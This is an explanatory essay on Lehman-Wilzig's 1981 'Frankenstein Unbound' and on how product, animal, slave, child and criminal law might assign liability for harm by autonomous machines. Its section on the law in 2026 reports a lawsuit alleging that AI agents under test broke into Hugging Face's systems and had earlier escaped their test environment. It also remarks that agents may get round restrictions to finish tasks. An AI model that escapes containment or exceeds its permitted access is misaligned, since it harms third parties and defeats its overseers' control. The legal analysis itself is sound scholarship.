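# Lehman-Wilzig's "Frankenstein Unbound" (1981): who answers for the harm an autonomous machine does?

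## The article, its question and its picture of intelligent machines

Sam Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein Unbound* is an early scholarly attempt to work out who should be legally responsible for harm that an intelligent machine does on its own. It appeared in *Futures*, a journal of forecasting and planning, in December 1981, with the subtitle "Towards a Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence".

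When somebody drives a car into a shop window, the driver pays. Suppose instead that a machine that has learned from experience picks its own way of doing a job and hurts a bystander through a step that neither its maker nor its owner chose or foresaw. Somebody has to bear the cost, and perhaps somebody deserves punishment, but it is less clear who. Lehman-Wilzig called such a machine a "humanoid" and looked for the answer in existing legal rules for products, dangerous animals, slaves, people of diminished capacity, children and agents.

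Lehman-Wilzig was a political scientist, not a lawyer. He earned a doctorate in government at Harvard in 1976 and joined Bar-Ilan University in Israel the following year, where he wrote much of his early work on Israeli protest and Jewish political thought. The article grew out of a conference paper with a more lurid title, "Frankenstein Unbound: The Computer/Criminal in the Cyborg Age". According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he presented it in April 1979 at the State University of New York at Albany, at a meeting on the humanities in a computerized world.

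The published version has two halves. One deals with the dangers of artificial intelligence by describing what such machines can do, what they may soon do, and how they might cause harm. The other considers possible legal futures by examining which principles from existing legal categories might apply to these machines. The legal half relies on the technical one, because what a machine can do determines whether it is more like a faulty appliance or a disobedient child. Any exaggeration of its abilities will therefore lead to a mistake about the law.

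### Some law for the non-lawyer

Harm can lead to two kinds of legal case. In a civil case, the injured person sues for compensation, as when a cyclist recovers her hospital bills from the careless driver who hit her. Lawyers call a civil wrong like this careless driving a tort. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and seeks punishment, so the same driver may also go to prison if he was drunk.

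Most claims for accidental injury depend on fault. A cyclist hit by a car, for example, must show that the driver took less care than a reasonable driver would have. Strict liability removes that burden. In many places a firm that blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every sensible precaution. The difference matters for machines that learn, because such a machine might injure someone even though its designer, seller and owner had all been careful. The victim would then get no compensation under a fault rule, whereas strict liability would require one of those three to pay.

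Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong. A bakery pays when its delivery driver runs over a pedestrian on his round, even if the bakery hired and trained him well. The doctrine may not extend to a robot driver, because the bakery is liable only if the driver committed a tort, and it is far from obvious that a machine can commit one.

Most serious crimes also require *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind, which means intent, recklessness or something similar. A man who takes someone else's umbrella, sincerely thinking it is his own, is not a thief. A robot that is only a tool doesn't raise this problem. Hallevy, in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, compares such a robot to screwdrivers, cars and telephones, and says the difficulty arises with machines to which people have begun to attribute thought.

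A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit, though it has neither a body nor a mind. Solum, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, later asked whether an AI could be a legal person, as companies and human beings are. He called the question theoretical because no program at the time had capacities that would justify a serious judicial inquiry.

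These ideas overlap in practice. Turner, in *Responsibility for AI*, surveys negligence, product liability, vicarious liability, insurance and criminal law, among other regimes, and finds in each a tension over whether to treat AI systems as objects. Lehman-Wilzig stresses "humanoid" criminality in his abstract, which suggests guilt and punishment, but he later compares legal categories partly by their "tort responsibility", which concerns who compensates whom. A court can make an owner pay for what a machine did without deciding whether the machine intended it, but to convict the machine, the court would need some account of its mind. Much of Lehman-Wilzig's interest in what machines are like, as opposed to what they do, makes sense only if criminal responsibility is at issue.

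### Six powers and a test for life

On the article's second page Lehman-Wilzig lists six things that researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had "already created or proven" that AI could do. The list survives at length, with its sources, in a long quotation by McNally and Inayatullah, in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*. They were planners with the Hawaii state courts who argued that robots would one day have rights. According to the list, AI machines can:

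1. imitate the behaviour of any other machine;
2. show curiosity, react to the sight of themselves and recognise others of their kind;
3. learn from their own mistakes;
4. be as "creative" and "purposive" as humans;
5. reproduce themselves, in five different ways;
6. live without any fixed limit, by repairing themselves.

The phrase "created or proven" covers physical machines in laboratories, machines that existed only as mathematics, and at least one claim that had neither kind of support.

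The claim about imitation was the most secure. Lehman-Wilzig took it from the mathematician John von Neumann, and it rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that a single general-purpose machine, given suitable instructions, can carry out any procedure that any other computing machine can. Every ordinary computer of 1981 could do this within the limits of its memory. The result covers only calculation, so simulating a crane does not enable a computer to lift a load.

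Lehman-Wilzig's examples of curiosity and self-recognition come from the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who built small wheeled robots, his "tortoises", in the late 1940s. Each had a light sensor, a touch switch, two motors and a couple of valves. It wandered about scanning for light, steered towards a moderate light and turned away from a dazzling one. Walter also fitted a small lamp that went out whenever the sensor found a light. When a tortoise faced a mirror, its sensor detected the lamp's reflection and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the lamp came back on and the cycle repeated, so the robot flickered and jigged in front of the mirror. Two tortoises facing each other behaved similarly. Lehman-Wilzig is reporting real behaviour, and he carefully defines self-recognition as reacting to the sight of oneself. But the circuit contained no representation of the tortoise itself,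 so a reader who took "self-recognition" in the ordinary sense would badly overrate the machine.

Some machines could also learn from their mistakes, but only in narrow settings. Lehman-Wilzig cites *God and Golem, Inc.* by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on this point. The standard example of the period was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which with experience adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board. It eventually beat Samuel, but it could not have applied what it learned to chess.

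The claim about creativity and purpose is much weaker. Lehman-Wilzig quotes another of Wiener's books for the idea that machines will even look "for purposes which they can fulfill". Wiener was discussing the work of the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose homeostat had four linked electrical units and, when disturbed, tried random settings one after another until it settled down. "Purpose" there meant something close to a stable state. That is far less than being "as" purposive as human beings, and no experiment or proof of the time showed that machines could match them. The article supports the claim about creativity with a definition. If creating is only the "juxtaposing of previously existing information", as Lehman-Wilzig puts it on the next page, then a machine that shuffles information qualifies, but so do many things that nobody would call creative.

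Self-reproduction was theoretical. Von Neumann had considered five models of it and worked out one in detail. In that model, a pattern on an enormous grid of cells, each following simple rules, could construct a copy of itself. This showed that a machine could reproduce without logical contradiction. The article singles out a different model, the "probabilistic" one, in which random changes would let powerful automata evolve from weak ones, much as species do. Von Neumann had only planned that model when he died in 1957. The idea of an unbounded life span comes from Michael Arbib's textbook on the mathematics of automata, and it also applied to idealised machines.

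McNally and Inayatullah wanted to believe in the robots, but the evidence they give shows how limited machines still were a few years later. They quote a remark from 1983 that no program could tell a dish from a cup. They also use a list of seven abilities that mark an expert, drawn up by Randall Davis of MIT, and credit computers with three of them: solving problems, explaining results and learning from experience. They thought computers could not reprogram themselves or break rules when necessary. Another of their examples is a machinist in Michigan who stepped into an industrial robot's working area and died when its arm pinned him against a safety pole. Better vision and more careful programming might have saved him. The robot was far less capable than the humanoid in the article, and it killed him because its abilities were too limited.

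By 2026 the balance has changed, though not evenly. Developers now train nearly all AI systems by having them learn from errors, on a far larger scale than Samuel did. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, choose their own intermediate goals and produce original proofs and working software, so the entry on creativity and purpose no longer looks absurd, though a person still usually sets the overall task. Software is easy to reproduce because copying a model means copying files, but no robot builds another from raw materials unaided. Agents can also repair faulty code, while technicians replace faulty chips. Lehman-Wilzig also quotes a popular 1971 book's claim that a breed of robots was evolving that could "even feel" emotions, but whether any machine feels anything remains unsettled.

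The article then moves from the powers of machines to whether they are alive. The mathematician John Kemeny had proposed six criteria that separate living from inanimate matter: metabolism, locomotion, reproducibility, individuality, intelligence and a "natural" composition. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Kemeny concluded that AI mechanisms clearly meet all six. That conclusion requires a generous reading of the criteria, in which drawing current from a battery counts as metabolism and copying on von Neumann's grid counts as reproduction. The criterion of natural composition seems designed to exclude machines, which can meet it only if "natural" loses most of its usual meaning.

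Lehman-Wilzig also cites Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, by then a leading critic of AI. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking up key phrases and turning them back on the user, and he was shocked by how readily people confided in it. Despite his criticism of AI, he accepted that a computer could be complex and autonomous enough to be called an "organism". He saw no limit in principle to the intelligence it might reach, but did not expect much of this in the "visible future". His concession is useful evidence that such machines are possible in principle, but it does not support the claim that they had already arrived.

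A more basic problem with the appeal to life is that liability does not depend on being alive. Companies regularly pay damages although they are not alive, and a living tree is not liable when its branch falls. Liability in tort and criminal law depends on narrower questions, such as whether anyone could have foreseen or prevented what the machine did, and whether the machine could understand and control its own conduct. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) came closer to this in a lecture on the same theme, which made volition, the ability to choose one's behaviour, the point at which the law would have to stop treating a machine as a kind of animal. That is a better test than Kemeny's, but it comes from the 2007 restatement and should not be attributed to the 1981 article.

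### Harm, and whether novels count as evidence

According to his abstract, Lehman-Wilzig then sets out four general categories of harmful AI behaviour, with illustrations from cybernetic research and science fiction. McNally and Inayatullah borrow much from the article, including its legal categories, but they don't use this classification.

Lehman-Wilzig used fiction deliberately. Four years earlier he had published an essay on Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, "Science Fiction as Futurist Prediction", which appears in his list of *Publications*. In 1981 he briefly defends using fiction on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance the impossible from the merely fantastic, and that many things sensible people dismissed have since come about. A lawyer who dismisses every imagined case as fantasy will therefore dismiss some that later come to court. In his view, the story of a creature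 turning on its creator, which he calls centuries if not millennia old, had just become possible.

Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar who argued in *Robots as Products* (2013) for a realistic analysis of robots and liability, rejected this. He replied that fiction is no better at predicting technology and should not guide legal analysis.

Bertolini has the stronger case on prediction. If nobody can tell the impossible from the fantastic, then novelists cannot either, so the argument gives no reason to expect any particular story to come true, only a reason not to rule it out. The record also supports Bertolini. Fiction taught its readers to picture the intelligent machine as one body with one will, and the word "humanoid" brings that picture into the legal discussion. But the AI agents of 2026 are mostly software running in data centres, often as many copies of one model at once. If one copy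 does harm, it is unclear whether "the machine" that did it is that copy, the model, or the whole service, and a law written for a walking robot would not help much in deciding.

But a story can be useful without being a forecast. Lawyers often test rules on invented cases to see whether the rules give tolerable answers, however unlikely the facts. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, is a good example. McNally and Inayatullah consider writing laws of this sort into a robot's memory, with an instruction to shut down if they conflict, but see that the robot may have to choose between one person and many, or that shutting down may itself injure someone. Bertolini's warning applies when an author slides from "this could happen" to "the law must prepare for this now", because preparation takes money and attention that existing machines also require.

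The objection also applies more strongly to the half of the article about the dangers, which relies partly on fiction, than to the legal half, which draws on rules that courts and legislators had made for real disputes. A reader who thinks the humanoid is a fantasy can still examine those rules, as long as they ask what a machine would have to be able to do before each one applied.

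## The machine as a product or a dangerous animal

The product is the least demanding legal category, because a machine needs no special abilities to count as one. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Lehman-Wilzig discusses it on page 447 of the 1981 article. In the passage that McNally and Inayatullah quote, he says liability may extend beyond the manufacturer to importers, wholesalers and retailers, to any of their employees who were personally negligent, and to repairers, installers, inspectors and certifiers.

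A long chain of potentially liable parties helps the victim, who seldom knows where things went wrong and may find that the manufacturer is abroad or bankrupt. But in American law, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable, at least in principle, whereas someone who repairs or inspects one is selling a service and is normally liable only for carelessness.

### A security robot injures a visitor

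Suppose a warehouse buys a security robot. One company built it, another wrote the software, a dealer imported it and an installer gave it a map of the building. The robot's job is to get strangers out of restricted areas, and its software adjusts its behaviour according to how quickly they leave. After three months it has learned to drive at people fast, because that makes them leave sooner. Nobody at any of these firms chose that tactic. An elderly visitor then takes a wrong turn into the loading bay, cannot step aside in time, and breaks her hip when the robot hits her.

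To win a product liability claim, she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a miswired bumper sensor. A warning defect might be a manual with no notice that the robot changes its behaviour with experience. Her best case is a design defect, for which she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A speed limit near people that the robot could not learn to override would be enough.

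Courts often decide such cases by weighing costs against benefits, using a test like the formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under that formula, the maker should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Say the speed limiter adds $50 to the price of each robot, and one in 2,000 robots without it will cause an injury costing $300,000. The expected loss is $150 per robot, so the maker should have fitted the limiter. This test is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care, so "strict" liability helps the visitor less than its name suggests.

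The robot's maker would probably pay, and the dealer might have to. The installer would pay if it had carelessly marked the loading bay on the map as a full-speed area. The warehouse company did not supply the robot, so it would pay only if it was careless, for instance if its manager had ignored staff complaints about the robot. When several parties are liable for the same injury, the victim can often collect the whole sum from whichever of them has money, which McNally and Inayatullah call the deep pockets principle.

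Lehman-Wilzig also saw that product liability would be hard to apply when a robot kills, because the manufacturer of its arms, the software designer or the owner might be liable. In 1981 lawyers mostly thought of products as physical objects, and it was unclear whether a program counted as one. A visitor whose hip is broken by a robot cannot be expected to know whether a motor or a line of code caused the injury. The difficulty is manageable if one company answers for the finished robot and settles with its suppliers afterwards, but less so if the owner later installs software from a firm the maker has never heard of.

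Product liability is harder to apply to a machine that has changed since its sale. McNally and Inayatullah imagine a manufacturer arguing that the robot has reprogrammed itself, that its new owner has reprogrammed it, or even that it is alive and should pay its own damages. European law allowed a more modest version of this defence for decades. Under the product liability directive of 1985, a producer was not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The warehouse robot's maker could argue that the robot left the factory without its dangerous habit. The visitor would reply that the defect was there from the start, since the maker had sold a machine with no limit on what it could learn to do around people. The outcome would then depend largely on how generally the court describes the defect.

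### The same robot as an animal

If a court treated the robot as an animal, the visitor would sue the warehouse company, because liability for animals falls on the keeper. How easily she won might depend on whether the robot was known to be dangerous, a distinction as old as the Book of Exodus. There, when one man's ox kills another's, the two owners share the loss, but an owner who knew that his ox gored and did not pen it in bears all of it. Under a similar rule in English common law, the keeper of a tiger was strictly liable for any harm it did, while the keeper of a dog was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog was vicious. This is why people say that every dog gets one free bite. California and many other places have since abolished the free bite by statute.

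The warehouse company would argue that its robot should be treated like a dog. The robot had never hurt anyone, so the visitor would have to prove carelessness. The next person it ran down would have a much easier claim, because the company would then know it was dangerous. The visitor would answer that a heavy machine that charges at strangers is more like a tiger. Robots also differ from animals in that thousands of them may run the same software. If an identical robot injured somebody in another city last month, it is unclear whether the warehouse company knows that its own is dangerous. The maker is much more likely to have heard about the injury.

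Lehman-Wilzig calls the difference in tort between product liability and liability for dangerous animals "relatively small" (pp. 448-449). That is fair if the only issue is whether the victim can recover without proving carelessness. But the animal rule makes the user liable instead of the maker, so a family could have to pay if its domestic robot injured a neighbour. The dispute would then be about what the user knew rather than how the robot was designed. The rule also shifts the incentive to prevent accidents from the maker, who can put a speed limiter in every robot, to a user such as a warehouse, which can only watch its own robots or switch them off.

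Lehman-Wilzig thought the important change in applying animal law to a machine was a "quantum jump from a metaphysical standpoint", because the machine becomes a "legal entity with properties of consciousness, if not some semblance of free will". He added that further legal steps would then be inevitable.

In a later lecture, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) gave more of his reasoning and a milder account, which dropped the "semblance of free will" from 1981. Ancient Jewish law required a master to supervise a goring ox much more closely than docile sheep. He infers that the law treated animals as conscious, since otherwise they would need no supervision, but not as having volition, since people knew in advance how each kind would behave.

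The need for supervision doesn't imply consciousness either, because fire also needs supervision. Exodus requires a man who starts a fire to pay for the grain it burns. The Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, lists the ox, the open pit and the spreading fire among the main sources of damage. The rabbis noticed that an ox has a living spirit and a fire does not, but they based liability for both on the same ground, that such things tend to do damage and you are responsible for guarding them.

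Modern law also commonly imposes strict liability for blasting, though nobody thinks dynamite is conscious. English judges have extended the rule for animals to lifeless things. In the 1860s, water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through disused shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner, Rylands, had not been careless himself, but Mr Justice Blackburn still held him liable, reasoning partly from the old rule that a man is liable if his cattle stray into his neighbour's corn. A judge could likewise apply the rule to a robot without assuming that it has a mind.

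Punishment does not give Lehman-Wilzig better support. Exodus also commands people to stone an ox that kills a human being, but until 1846 English law made owners forfeit an object that had caused a death, or its value, and juries applied this to carts and railway engines. His claim survives only as a point about vocabulary. Lawyers describe animals as vicious or docile, and a court that got used to discussing a robot's temper might start to take the words literally, a mistake that the rule itself does not require.

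### Why Bertolini keeps robots among the products

Once consciousness is set aside, the choice between the two regimes is mostly practical. In *Robots as Products*, Bertolini argues for treating every existing robot as a product, and his case depends on distinguishing two meanings of "autonomous".

A machine with strong autonomy would be self-conscious, have free will and set its own goals. It could own property to compensate its victims with, and it could fear punishment. Bertolini found no existing robot of this kind, and thought that one would force a change in the law. Weak autonomy is the ability to work without supervision in a complicated environment, choosing the means to a goal that a human has set. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it and a driverless car has more. The warehouse robot has it too, since the company wanted the area cleared and the robot found its own tactic for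 doing so. Bertolini holds that a human, either the producer or the user, should answer for the result because a human chose the goal.

The distinction is useful, but Lehman-Wilzig's test for strong autonomy no longer works well. He suggested that a robot would have it if it could develop rational explanations for its actions. Language models now do this fluently, whether or not the explanations match what produced the behaviour, and that doesn't show that they have free will or fear prison. The definition can be kept without the test, but a court would then have no obvious way to apply the definition.

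Machines that learn are a harder case. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that they open a "responsibility gap", because it is unjust to blame a manufacturer for behaviour that it could neither predict nor control. Bertolini replies that most of the learning belongs to the design phase. A robot should finish learning before it goes on sale, just as a guide dog finishes its training before it is given to a blind person. The producer can then switch the learning off. Leaving it on is the producer's choice, and the producer should allow it only within safe limits.

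Bertolini tests this on one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. Bertolini would hold the producer liable, because anyone designing such an elevator can foresee that a conference might distort the pattern for a few days, and can provide a way to override the program. The reasoning is better than the example, since European product liability rules cover personal injury and damage to property but not a missed business opportunity.

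It depends on the difference between unpredictable and unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted that the warehouse robot would charge at this visitor on this afternoon, but it is easy to foresee that a machine which adjusts itself to make people leave quickly may frighten them. Bertolini calls a risk unforeseeable only if existing knowledge gives no means of recognising it, or if it comes from an extremely remote use. By that definition, most of what a learning machine does wrong is foreseeable, and the gap largely closes. The victim must still show that a safer design was possible.

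He rejects the comparison with animals for a related reason. The law makes keepers pay because animals are unpredictable and have no money, and because keepers benefit from having them. A robot working unattended need not be unpredictable. When a dog on a lead chases a cat and trips its owner, it is following its instincts against its training, whereas a robot that causes an accident has either misjudged something or made a choice that its program allowed.

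Bertolini's argument is convincing for vacuum cleaners and cars, because it relies on a list of what the machine is supposed to do, and their makers can provide one. It's less convincing for AI agents that accept almost any task and find their own way of doing it. An agent that gets round a restriction to finish its work looks more like the dog than he allowed, even though it has no instincts. Bertolini did say that different considerations would apply to a robot that modified itself to perform tasks outside its original purpose.

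He also accepts that an owner may be liable in negligence, for example by ignoring the instructions and leaving a door open, so that the vacuum cleaner strays and damages a neighbour's property. For driverless cars he suggests going further. The owner would carry compulsory insurance and compensate the victim, then recover the money from the producer if the car turned out to be defective. A similar scheme would suit the warehouse visitor well. She could claim from the company whose building she was in, and leave it to argue with the maker about the software. Convenience and insurance would justify this without comparing the robot to an ox.

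### The law in 2026

European legislators have largely treated the machine as a product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules will govern older machines for years.

Software is now expressly a product, whether it is stored on a device or used over the internet. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, which is the conclusion Bertolini wanted.

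The directive also narrows the defence that the defect arose after the product went on the market. A manufacturer cannot use it where the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control, so the argument that McNally and Inayatullah imagined, that the robot had reprogrammed itself, would be little help to a European manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The original manufacturer would therefore have a stronger defence if the owner had rebuilt the robot's software.

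The practical gain for the warehouse visitor is that her case becomes easier to prove. She must still establish a defect, an injury and a causal link, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The maker may then try to rebut the presumption.

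If she sued the warehouse company for carelessness, she would have no such help from the EU. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against careless users.

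In the United States the status of software is less settled. Florida has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of its ten counts are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. To rule on those counts, a court may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

California has taken a different approach to an incident much closer to what Lehman-Wilzig had in mind. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, its company OpenAI Group PBC, and "Does 1-100", a placeholder for people or firms that the state may identify later. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on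 Hugging Face", attributing the agents' actions to the company itself.

The two statutes on the front page deal with unfair competition and public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. Neither statute requires the state to classify the agents as products, animals or anything else. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. The remedies Bonta seeks are meant to protect the public and would not by themselves compensate Hugging Face.

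Bonta alleges both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are consistent under the distinction Bertolini drew, although a defence lawyer may present them as a contradiction. OpenAI did not need to know what its agents would do on a particular day if it knew that they sometimes took destructive steps to complete their tasks and still tested them without adequate safeguards.

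European product liability would have been little use here. It exempts a maker that has not put its product on the market or into service, and these agents were running on experimental models. It also compensates only human beings, and Hugging Face is a company. A keeper's liability does not depend on a sale. Bonta says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out of the test environment. If he can prove that, OpenAI's position will resemble that of the owner in Exodus who knew that his ox gored and failed to pen it in. Bonta's claim, however, is for nuisance and unfair competition.

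## The machine as a slave, a person of diminished capacity, a child or an agent

A court can settle the security robot's accident under product law or animal law without considering what the robot understood. Lehman-Wilzig's other four categories come from rules about human beings, who understand at least part of what they do. Under those rules, a court can therefore divide responsibility between the person who acted and the person in charge, and may punish one while making the other pay.

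Earlier writers had applied product liability to computers. According to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, applying the rules on slaves, children and people of diminished capacity appears to have been Lehman-Wilzig's own idea. These are still only comparisons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter, so courts trace the harm they do back to a person.

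### Slaves

In the lecture he published in 2007, Lehman-Wilzig reported that Jewish law did not make masters pay for injuries their slaves caused, because slaves could understand the consequences of their behaviour. Roman law, he said, likewise did not hold masters liable for their slaves' crimes, but it did hold them liable in civil cases. He added that American law followed Roman law, except that nobody owed compensation if the slave had caused the harm in self-defence.

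Lehman-Wilzig is right about the Jewish rule but gives only part of the reason for it. In the Mishnah, the Sadducees complain that the Pharisees make a man pay for damage by his ox but not by his slave. The Pharisees answer that a slave has understanding, and that if masters had to pay, a slave with a grudge could burn a stranger's grain to make his master pay for it. Under another passage, the slave himself must pay if he is later freed. This rule would be very bad for the visitor with the broken hip, because the warehouse company would owe her nothing and the robot would never have the money to pay what it owed her.

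The Roman rule gave victims more, though less than the lecture implies. When a slave stole or damaged something, the victim sued the master, who could either pay or hand over the slave, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The Romans had a similar rule for animals. A master who knew what his slave was doing and could have stopped him lost that choice and had to pay in full. Suppose the visitor's injury costs $300,000 and the robot is worth $40,000. The company could give her the robot and owe nothing more, unless it had known that the robot was charging at people. McNally and Inayatullah made a similar proposal in the 1980s, that an offending robot be given to the injured party for his economic use.

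American law had no single rule on whether masters were liable for harm their slaves did. In 1802 a South Carolina court refused to make a master pay when his slaves' carelessness with a fire damaged a neighbour's property, while Louisiana's civil code made masters liable but let them surrender the slave instead of paying. The claim about self-defence is doubtful as a general rule. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 excused a slave who struck a white person on his owner's orders and in his owner's defence, and made the owner answerable instead. It did not excuse a slave who struck a white person to defend himself.

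The comparison still appeals because it seems to offer an answer when no other defendant can be held liable. In an imagined case that Fortune (2015) published, a robot's seller proves that it took all reasonable care and that nothing similar had happened in millions of hours of use. The judge can find nobody else to hold liable and turns to the American slave codes.

Pagallo (2011), in *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, finds a more useful model in Roman commercial law. Some Roman slaves ran banks and estates and made contracts that bound their masters. A master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which still legally belonged to the master. If the slave's business failed, the master's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund. Pagallo suggests giving robots a similar fund, so that owners need not fear ruin and people who deal with the robots know there is money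 to claim.

The fund was one of several remedies. A master who had authorised a particular deal, or put the slave in charge of a shop, could owe the whole debt. Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, recommend this mixture as a model because it allowed for the competing interests of owners and the outsiders who dealt with their slaves. Romans expected slaves to make their own decisions and knew that some would turn out badly.

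This arrangement works better for contracts than for accidents. A supplier can ask how large a robot's fund is and refuse to deal with it, but the visitor had no such chance. Pagallo recognises that the *peculium* was not meant for accidents, but suggests that an owner's liability might still stop at the value of the robot's fund plus any compulsory insurance. Compensation would then depend almost entirely on the amount of insurance. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (New York, 1966), a taxi ran down a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance, and the court would not let the pedestrian reach the owner's own money merely because he had divided the fleet this way. A robot with a small fund would protect its owner in the same way, without the need for separate companies.

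The philosopher Luciano Floridi drew a different lesson from Rome in the *Financial Times* in February 2017, after the European Parliament raised the possibility of legal status for robots. He warned that giving robots legal personality would let the people who ought to control them escape their responsibilities. The warning is sound, but the slave rules suggest that it is too narrow, because an owner can also avoid paying when the robot is not a legal person. Jewish masters were not liable for harm their slaves did, and Roman masters' liability was capped, although the slaves were property under both systems.

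The whole comparison also faces a moral objection. Slaves were people, and the law that called them property did them a terrible wrong. It recognized their understanding mainly when this suited an owner or a prosecutor. If robots have no inner life, there is little reason to borrow from such a system, because company law already limits liability and agency law already lets one person make contracts for another. Copying the system would repeat the wrong if some future robot did have an inner life. Pagallo says plainly that he does not want anyone to treat robots as slaves, and one can learn from the *peculium* without approving of slavery. But any part of it that would help the visitor can be described without the word "slave".

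### People of diminished capacity, and children

Lehman-Wilzig uses the term "diminished capacity" for people who are legally independent but less able than others to initiate actions or understand the consequences (1981, p. 450, quoted by McNally and Inayatullah). In the later lecture, he includes people with intellectual disabilities and people with mental illness, and says that they lose only some of their rights.

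The category of diminished capacity was designed mainly for criminal cases. A defendant who did not understand what he was doing may have a defence of insanity, and in England a lesser impairment can reduce murder to manslaughter. In civil cases, however, American judges generally expect an adult with a mental illness to take as much care as anyone else, and hold him liable if he does not. A hospital or carer is liable only for its own carelessness in looking after him. The warehouse visitor would therefore have a claim against the robot, which has no money, and a claim against the company only if it had supervised the robot badly. The category was also made for people who are legally independent, and a robot that somebody owns is not.

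McNally and Inayatullah objected that robots would probably be the most intelligent of species, so the doubt would be about their ethical decisions. They preferred to compare a robot to a "whiz kid", with plenty of brain power and little wisdom. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) similarly separates a child's intelligence from its ability to make decisions. The later break-in at Hugging Face supports this distinction, because it took considerable skill but a sensible adult with that skill would not have done it.

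Lehman-Wilzig's history of childhood is less reliable. He says that medieval Europeans treated children as "little adults", punishable at almost any age, and that children's lives improved as the law took away their autonomy. But English common law came to hold that a child under seven could not commit a serious crime, and that a prosecutor had to prove that a child between seven and fourteen knew the act was wrong. His advice doesn't depend on the history. He wanted a machine's rights and obligations to keep pace with its capabilities, and the law still doesn't let a ten-year-old sign a lease, even if the child is brilliant at chess.

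If the robot were a child, the visitor's chances of compensation would depend on where she lived. In English and American common law, parents are liable for harm their child does if they were careless themselves, for example by leaving a loaded gun within reach, but not simply because they are the parents. Many American states also make parents pay for damage a child does deliberately, usually up to a fixed amount. Pagallo describes a stricter rule, under which parents are liable unless they prove that they could not have prevented the harm. The warehouse company would struggle to prove that, since it could have turned the robot off when visitors were expected.

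It is less obvious who the parent is. The maker gave the robot something like an upbringing, and the warehouse had custody of it when it did the harm. The same people usually raise a human child and have custody of it, so family law offers little help in dividing the damages between the maker and the warehouse.

### Could a court punish the robot?

Children also matter in criminal law because adults sometimes use them to commit crimes. If a man sends a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs, only the man is guilty. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) made this the first of three models for crimes involving AI and called it "perpetration-via-another".

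If the warehouse manager had programmed the robot to run down a union organiser, he would be guilty of assault, just as if he had used a forklift. Abbott and Sarch, who give the example of the child in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), note that if an AI is merely a tool, prosecutors can charge its user directly and don't need the doctrine. It becomes useful only if the machine is independent enough for the user to argue that the act was no longer his. The doctrine also requires the user to have intended the harm or known that it would happen. Nobody at the warehouse did, so no one would be convicted of injuring the visitor under this model.

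Hallevy's second model covers a programmer or user who should have foreseen the crime as a natural and probable consequence of his conduct. He may have been careless, with no criminal plan, or he may have planned a different crime from the one the AI committed. Abbott and Sarch find the model's name odd, because the doctrine of natural and probable consequences normally applies to someone who is already an accomplice to a crime. For the careless programmer, the model amounts to ordinary criminal negligence or recklessness. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that in Australia, manslaughter by negligence requires a failure so serious that it deserves criminal punishment. If the visitor had died, an installer who had mislabelled the loading bay might owe damages without having committed a crime. A manager who had watched the robot knock down two people and left it running would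 be at greater risk of conviction.

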